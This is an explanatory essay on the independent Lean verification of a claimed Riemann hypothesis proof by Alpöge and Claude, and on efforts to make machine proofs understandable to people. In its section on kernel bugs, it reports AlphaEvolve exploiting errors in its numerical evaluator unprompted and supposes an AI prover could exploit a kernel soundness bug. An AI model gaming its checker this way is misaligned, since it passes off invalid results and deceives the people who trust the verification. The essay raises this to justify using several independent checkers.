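Most of Mathlib relies on these axioms, so a mathematician who accepts the library has already accepted them. No step in the proof relied on a compiled program's output without the kernel checking that output, because such a step would have added an axiom to the list.

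Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel catches any theorem that a program in the source files added without a kernel check, and unwire.hk reports that every module passed.

A theorem can pass all these checks and still be the wrong theorem:

```
namespace Other
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Other
```

Inside the namespace `Other`, the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the new definition, which is just "true". The theorem compiles, the kernel accepts it and it needs no axioms. Nobody could be sure of spotting such a definition by reading 17 million lines, so the communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the intended statement. Two independent tools, comparator and the compare function of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library has exactly this statement. *Гипотеза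 Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five main theorems to their specified statements.

The remaining checks used an export of the proof. Alpöge's source files total roughly 239 million bytes, while the export has more than 61.5 billion because it spells out the steps that tactics generate. The export contains only data, so no program hidden in the source files can run during a check. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild, on a machine without a network connection, reproduced the export byte for byte, so the file that people checked is the one that the published code produces.

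Three independently written checkers then examined the proof. In Sutherland's record, nanoda accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds. The third, lean4lean, checked the modules separately. On five modules, it first reached its limit on computation steps and stopped without a verdict. Those modules passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

The reports differ slightly on whether the official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had, but Sutherland's record shows two long checks with that kernel still running on the afternoon of 22 November. The difference matters little, because someone else may have finished first and the kernel had already accepted each module separately. According to Techno-Science (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of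 Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

The number of independent checks is also reassuring because none of them requires anyone to trust Anthropic. The release came a day after the company's stock market debut, and Alpöge himself called the timing "horrible".

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is small, but like any software it can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. The dangerous kind is a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

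Lean's kernel speeds up arithmetic with large whole numbers by using a special routine instead of unfolding their definitions. If this routine got a single multiplication wrong, the kernel would accept both a theorem stating the wrong answer and an ordinary proof that the answer is different. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would "prove" the Riemann hypothesis.

When someone finds a soundness bug, developers fix the kernel, and users can recheck their existing proofs with the new version. Any proof that relied on the bug will then fail. Most proofs are unaffected, because a person writing ordinary mathematics is unlikely to exploit a rare bug by accident. An AI system that revises its code until the kernel accepts it may be more likely to do so. AlphaEvolve found and exploited errors in its numerical evaluator without being asked to, and an AI system writing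 Lean proofs could exploit a kernel bug in a similar way.

The main reason for using several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, because the official kernel is written in C++, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. However, they all implement the same logical rules, so they would all accept a proof that exploited a flaw in those rules.

The checkers con-leche and con-ron also address this possibility. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs still depend on assumptions. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's rules never lead to a false theorem must assume something those rules can't prove.

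Some of the infrastructure was also new. According to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, comparator launched in June 2026 and a public benchmark for independent checkers launched in April 2026. New tools are more likely to contain undiscovered mistakes, so agreement between separately written ones is more valuable.

### What people still have to trust

Lean's logic has to be consistent, and for this theorem consistency is all the logic needs. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the zeta function would have a nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a finite calculation with strict error limits could in principle confirm it. Lean could check that calculation, so it would prove both the hypothesis and its negation. The hypothesis is therefore true if Lean's rules are consistent, the definitions are right and the checkers worked.

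The checkers have to do what their code specifies, which depends partly on compilers and operating systems. Writing the checkers in several programming languages helps because they then rely on different compilers.

Hardware can also fail, as when a stray electrical fault changes a 0 to a 1 in memory. But such faults are random, and dozens of people obtained the same export. It is very unlikely that separate machines made the same mistake among 61.5 billion bytes, or that such faults made several different checkers accept a bad proof.

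People still have to judge the definitions. The joint statement relies on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. If they all overlooked the same mistake, every checker would confirm the wrong theorem. Their task is manageable because the theorem's formal statement depends only on Mathlib. Any definitions Claude and Alpöge introduced in the 17 million lines affect the proof but not the meaning of the result. People can therefore check the theorem without first interpreting any concepts the machine may have contributed.

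### The generalised version

Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name that mathematicians use for several claims. The verified theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions, which modify the sum for ζ(s) by a repeating pattern of numbers called a character. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The result covers the L-functions of all such characters, whatever the length of their pattern, but not those of elliptic curves or other wider families. A theorem that assumes the generalised hypothesis therefore becomes unconditional only if its proof uses the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions alone.

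The pattern 1, 0 keeps only the odd terms of the zeta sum, and its L-function is (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s). The extra factor is zero near s = 9.06i, where the real part is 0. A formal statement that every zero has real part 1/2, except those at whole numbers, would therefore be false. Mathematicians avoid this problem by considering only zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. The evidence for the generalised version comes from Sutherland's checks of the five theorems, some of which relate to it. Those checks are equally strong evidence that the proofs are valid, but anyone citing a generalised theorem should also read its formal statement.

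### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, later told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge and that its rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has since moved the hypothesis from its unsolved problems to its "active problems". The headline says the institute has recognised the solution, but the article describes only the start of a review. The article also attributes the proof to another mathematician, Michael Atiyah, so it is a weak source for the details.

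Under the rules, a solution must normally appear in a recognised mathematics journal, though the institute's board can accept less strict conditions if its scientific advisers recommend it. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. By early December 2026, no journal had published a full account for human readers, although Rubinstein had drafted a guide and one team had reportedly cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Even if a qualifying paper had appeared that month, the institute could not have awarded the prize before December 2028.

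Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet.

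## Turning machine proofs into proofs people can follow

Mathematicians have previously faced correct proofs that nobody understood. In October 1996, William McCune's program EQP, written at Argonne National Laboratory, solved a problem that had been open for about sixty years. Its proof was nearly unreadable, but people later rewrote it to make its ideas clear.

### The Robbins problem

The problem is about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" (written +) and "not" (written n). In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from three. Two of them are that the order and the grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

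n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This law holds for "or" and "not" because the left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is x. The open question was whether the three laws imply all the others.

People had already made the problem easier for a machine. Steve Winker had proved that the answer is yes if there are always two elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c). EQP spent about eight days combining equations until it found such a pair. A typical step applies the third law to itself. With x and y swapped, the law is

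n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y

Now replace x by n(x) + y, and y by n(x + y). One part of the result is the left side of the law again, so it can be replaced by y. This leaves

n(y + n(n(x) + y + n(x + y))) = n(x + y)

Anyone can check this step, but it is hard to see why anyone would take it. It helps to give a name to the pattern n(n(a) + b), which means "a but not b", and write it as a − b. The equation becomes

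n(y + (x − (y + n(x + y)))) = n(x + y)

If we ignore the outer n, this means that combining y with the part of x outside y gives x + y. Subtracting n(x + y) as well changes nothing, because n(x + y) contains only what is outside both x and y. This reading assumes the laws of Boolean algebra, which the proof has not yet established, so it explains the equation but does not prove it.

Several mathematicians reworked the whole proof. Ingo Dahn published a revised version in 1998, Louis Kauffman redrew the equations with nested boxes instead of n, and Allen Mann wrote out a complete proof that includes Winker's part. They could do this because EQP's proof fits on about a page.

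A short proof can still resist. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, describes another of McCune's results, from a program called OTTER. It shows that a single equation is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

In a group, everything on the left cancels except u. The proof that the equation implies all the group laws takes about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how each of the first three lines leads to the next. He says he could never use this definition in his course.

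He has a more encouraging example from AlphaProof. Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing as n grows. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime, which is a habit of number theorists. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, and he doesn't know why. But it is easy to see why the choice works:

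1. Modulo ab + 1, the product ab equals −1, so −b is the inverse of a and −a is the inverse of b.
2. Powers of a and b repeat in a cycle. For infinitely many n, aⁿ is the inverse of a and bⁿ is the inverse of b. Then aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a are both 0, so ab + 1 divides the greatest common divisor.
3. If the divisor stops changing, ab + 1 must divide it for all large n, including those where aⁿ = 1. Then ab + 1 divides 1 + b, which is possible only if a = 1. By symmetry, b = 1.

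With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, ab + 1 is 7. It divides both numbers when n = 5 (35 and 245) but not when n = 6 (67 and 731). Venkatesh explains that AlphaProof in effect handled all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, whereas he took them one at a time. A number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches.

### 200 terabytes of cases

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

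There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. A little reasoning removes many of them. For instance, the number 3 can be ignored because it belongs to only one triple, and if 4 and 5 have the same colour, 3 can always have the other. The researchers' program split what remained into about a million cases and found a contradiction in each. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes.

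The proof uses only familiar concepts, and each case is simple logic. A person can also understand the plan, including why the cases cover every colouring. But nobody has found a reason why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the calculation. With the Robbins problem, people could look for patterns in a page of equations, but here it is more useful to read the method that generated the proof than the proof itself.

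### Reading the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is somewhere between these two, since it is far too long to read but seems to contain ideas that people could use. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Terence Tao thinks it draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures connecting distant parts of mathematics. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

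If these first impressions are right, the main obstacle to understanding the proof may be its length rather than unfamiliar concepts. That would be good news, since experts already know the vocabulary, though few people know all of it. The proof could still combine familiar ideas in a way that takes a long time to grasp.

Much of the length may also be background that Mathlib lacks. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof with 2.8 million lines. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. An AI model estimated that about 48% of the public code is background and shared infrastructure. One classical result takes about 650,000 lines, although the book that the formalization follows mentions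 it only in an opening footnote. The number of lines in a Lean proof is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is new.

Michael Rubinstein, who had repeated the checks on the Riemann proof, is writing a guide to it, partly with the help of AI. Superinteressante reports that the second version, dated 22 November, had 265 pages, and that a central step still depended on 13 hypotheses the guide doesn't prove. The Lean proof is complete, so these are gaps in the explanation, not in the theorem. If Rubinstein can match each hypothesis to a theorem in the Lean code, readers can rely on the hypotheses while they study the rest of the guide. But the code may prove that step in a different way, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code did in places, and then some of the hypotheses might not appear in it.

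The other reported advance is a much shorter version of the code. Datta writes that one team compressed the original 17.4 million lines to some 76,000, a cut of more than 99.5%, and that this version also passed. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues went from 3.2 million lines to 2.8 million, a cut of about 12%, by keeping only what the final theorem depended on. The much larger reduction Datta reports would probably need a different argument, or at least a drastic reorganisation. Datta doesn't name the team or describe its method, so the team itself needs to confirm the figure.

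Machine proofs can sometimes be shortened a great deal. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The name usually means that the zeros all stay to the left of some fixed line short of 1, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis's claim that they all lie on the line at 1/2. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had summarised the argument in half a page. He had also called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and said that any journal would reject them immediately.

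The half-page summary is for experts and can cite in a phrase what a student would need a chapter to learn, so it doesn't cut a newcomer's reading a hundredfold. But it does show that the proof had a short central idea, which was hard to see in its 49 pages. Radziwiłł could find that idea because he knew the field and had prose to read, whereas the Riemann proof came with only a four-page note.

### Code that others can't build on

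Lean users normally expect a formalisation to produce definitions and lemmas that later projects can import, but a proof can be valid without producing any.

The sphere-packing problem, which asks how densely equal balls can fill space, shows why it matters how generally a theorem is formalised. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions in 2016. Mathematicians planned a Lean version of her proof, and an AI system called Gauss completed it in early 2026. Her proof uses a theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies that, in every dimension, turns any function with certain properties into an upper limit on the density. Viazovska found the right function for dimension 8, and she and others soon found one for dimension 24. If the Cohn–Elkies theorem is formalised for all dimensions, a project on the 24-dimensional result can import it. Formalising only the dimension 8 case would make the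 eight-dimensional result just as certain, but the next project would have to prove the theorem again.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much larger example. The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that Claude formalised the proof in eleven days, producing some fourteen million lines. Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise a proof of the theorem for years. *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, explains that Claude's version follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard's project follows a more modern one.

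Claude's proof built on reusable work from Mathlib, Buzzard's project and an earlier Lean proof for a special class of exponents. Zhang and colleagues note that the proof's repository is described as an unmaintained research artifact that doesn't accept contributions. Others can still study it or extract parts, but they may have to redesign a lot before those parts work as a library.

Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, calls such code "write-only", and blames mainly its definitions. His example concerns lists of whole numbers that add up to 0. The *quality* of a list compares its largest entry with the primes that divide its entries. For (1, 8, −9), the largest entry is 9 in absolute value and the primes are 2 and 3, whose product is 6, so the quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. The quality of a set of lists is, roughly, the lowest level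 that only finitely many of them exceed. Ramaekers conjectured that this level is 1 for certain sets. GPT-6 Astra wrote most of a Lean disproof for lists of four numbers, while Tan's own library, written without AI, covers longer lists. Here are the two definitions, with their details left out:

```
def qualityLimsup : EReal := ...
def quality (A : Set (Fin n → ℤ)) : ℝ≥0∞ := ...
```

The first, from the AI's code, is a single number for the one set that the disproof needs. The second accepts any set A of lists of any length n. With it, a lemma such as "a larger set has at least as high a quality" is easy to state and use again. The AI's code also contained

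```
def a (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u
```

which gives a name to the operation of leaving a number unchanged. It saves no space, and some proof steps have to unfold it first.

Tan moved the AI's disproof into his own library without further AI help, so machine-written code can be repaired, at least when there isn't too much of it. Writing his own proofs by hand also helped him find an error in the published human argument, which claimed that a certain number had no factor in common with the prime 101 because it was larger than 101. That doesn't follow, since 202 is larger than 101 but divisible by it, and Tan found a case where the claim fails. He corrected the construction so that the problem can't arise. An AI system might have worked around the mistake, as GPT-6 Astra did when it was given a wrong factorisation.

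### Blueprints and milestones

Tan describes how large Lean projects worked before AI systems could write most of the code. The maintainers drew up a blueprint and divided it into small statements marked `sorry`, which volunteers proved one by one. The blueprint stayed readable however technical the code became. After one such project, on a theorem about Fourier series, people quickly reduced a constant in the result to about the tenth root of its original value.

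Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to AI agents. Their first attempt began in May 2026 and produced about 500,000 lines, but tasks such as "formalise this chapter" had no clear end, and mathematicians saw the code only after it was finished. In September the team started again:

1. Mathematicians chose a published account of Perelman's proof and wrote a blueprint that followed it.
2. The team selected 90 milestones along the route. Each had a Lean statement and the definitions that the statement needed.
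3. Reviewers compared each statement with its source. They then looked at the version Lean produces after filling in what the author left implicit, which can reveal a hidden assumption.
4. Agents proved the milestones in parallel. They could not change a statement that reviewers had fixed. If a statement turned out to be wrong, mathematicians corrected it.
5. A program compiled each finished piece and added it to the shared code.

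The main phase took just over two weeks and cost about $25,000 in subscriptions and servers. Some difficulties needed a mathematician. One milestone required a ring-shaped surface joining two loops. Two loops can wind the same number of times around a circle without such a surface existing, so the reviewers explicitly required that it exist.

The human-owned roadmap gives readers 90 statements to study in order. The code between them averages about 31,000 lines per statement, and Zhang and colleagues say that the agents sometimes departed from the book's route there. They regard the present version as unfinished, and plan to examine those departures, which may contain useful new arguments, and to turn the code into a maintained library.

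Rubinstein has to work in the opposite direction, recovering a plan from existing code. Alpöge and Claude presumably had some plan as they worked, so a good record of it could save readers a lot of time.

### Shortening proofs automatically

Programs can also tidy up proofs. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a small language model to rewrite Lean proofs without changing what they prove. The model receives a proof, a list of the goals after each tactic, a description in English and the lemmas that the proof uses. It writes 16 new versions. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and a program scores the rest in one of three ways:

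- *Length* is the number of tactics, and fewer is better.
- *Dependencies* is the number of lemmas cited by name, and fewer is better.
- *Modularity* is the number of separate subproofs, and more is better.

The model then trains on pairs of its own attempts, learning to prefer the higher-scoring one, and repeats the process for a few rounds. The table gives the average improvement per proof. A length score of 0.330 means the model removed about one tactic for every three proofs.

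| Model | Length | Dependencies | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| GPT-5, with the same extra information | 0.875 | 0.315 | 0.183 |

ImProver 2 is impressive for its size, but its changes are small, and it shortened only about one proof in eight. The main tests used proofs written by people, which are often already concise. The average saving was 0.016 tactics on Mathlib and 1.283 on a physics library. Long machine-made proofs may leave more room for shortening, but Ahuja and colleagues tried the method on only a few, from AlphaProof.

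A proof with a better score isn't necessarily easier to follow. In one example, the model replaced a step-by-step argument with a few powerful tactics that search for the details, which made the proof shorter but hid how the argument goes. The dependency score has a similar weakness, because such tactics can use many lemmas without naming them. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are stand-ins, and they did not ask maintainers which versions they preferred.

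A tool like this also takes the lemmas as given and rewrites one proof at a time. Radziwiłł's half page came from understanding the whole argument. After an AI system refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at distance 1 from each other, Will Sawin did something similar and, according to Yang-Hui He, found a better proof. For a proof of 17 million lines, deciding which parts are unnecessary is likely to matter much more than removing individual tactics.

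### Asking a model to explain

Some mathematicians now ask a model for an overview instead of reading its proof. Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, first asks for the new ideas and the general picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. Tao used a chatbot to discuss Alpöge and Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and to check some of the calculations. Tim Gowers found an argument by ChatGPT long-winded and had to ask for a new version written as a traditional paper.

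With his method, Kerr would probably notice if the details didn't fit the explanation, but someone who reads only the explanation couldn't. A model can clearly explain an argument that differs from the one in the code, and Lean can't check the explanation. A useful test would be to ask the model where the proof would fail if one assumption were removed, because a person can then remove it and see whether the prediction was right.

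In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages, which Superinteressante summarises as follows:

1. generating a proof
2. verifying it
3. explaining it
4. the community digesting the result
5. building it into theory and teaching

Tao thinks that AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't complete the other three alone. By this measure, the Riemann proof had finished the second stage within days and, two weeks later, was at the start of the third.

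Tao also uses the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof. Mathematicians who spend years on a problem learn which approaches fail and why, and which steps of the final argument matter. Some of this knowledge appears in the paper, and more of it in their talks and advice to students. Tao argues that a machine proof can pass every check and still come without this knowledge.

Part of the penumbra may be recoverable from failed attempts, since AI systems fail often and, unlike people, can keep a complete record. Zhang and colleagues used failed attempts to find missing assumptions and tasks that were too broad. If Anthropic published the records of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, they might show which ideas failed before the breakthrough. Someone would still have to separate the informative failures from mere mistakes.

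### Is understanding the purpose of a proof?

Tan distinguishes two meanings of "formalisation": examining every construction until people and machines can read the result equally well, and obtaining code that verifies the final statement. He thinks mathematics will be better off with the first. Yang-Hui He makes a related point about neural networks that predict mathematical quantities accurately but provide no explanation: "Accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics." His point is about predictions rather than proofs, though, and he welcomes the growing reliance on Lean for deciding what is true.

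The practical argument for understanding a proof is that the technique behind it often helps with other problems, whereas people can only cite a bare "yes". Venkatesh adds that concepts let people grasp large arguments with limited mental capacity and pass them on. But he also thinks machines will reduce the need for some concepts. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but wouldn't have built it if a machine could have given him the answer.

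Knowing only that a result is true is also useful. Many theorems assume some form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Datta points out that a valid proof of that form confirms them. One concerns a standard test for whether a number n is prime. If the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the version Alpöge claims, it is enough to run the test with bases up to 2(ln n)². For a number near 10¹⁸, that is about 3,400 quick calculations. A programmer can rely on this limit without understanding the proof. The gain is modest, because other methods can already determine whether n is prime without the hypothesis.

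The value of knowing that a statement is true, without understanding why, depends on what people can do with that knowledge. Few other results depend on the number 7,825, so most of the value of the Pythagorean triples proof lies in the methods used to produce it. Confirmation of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful even if nobody ever understood why it holds, but number theorists who hope to prove similar statements about elliptic curves would get much more from the method of proof.

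Verification also makes it safer to spend time on understanding a proof. At almost the same time as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, that also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil says that people wrote it without AI. It is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and the mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it. But Datta reports that Masullo called it incomplete, and many experts are waiting because an earlier attempt of his failed. Someone could spend a year on Masullo's manuscript and then find a fatal error. Rubinstein's readers don't run that risk with the theorem, although they may still find mistakes in the guide.
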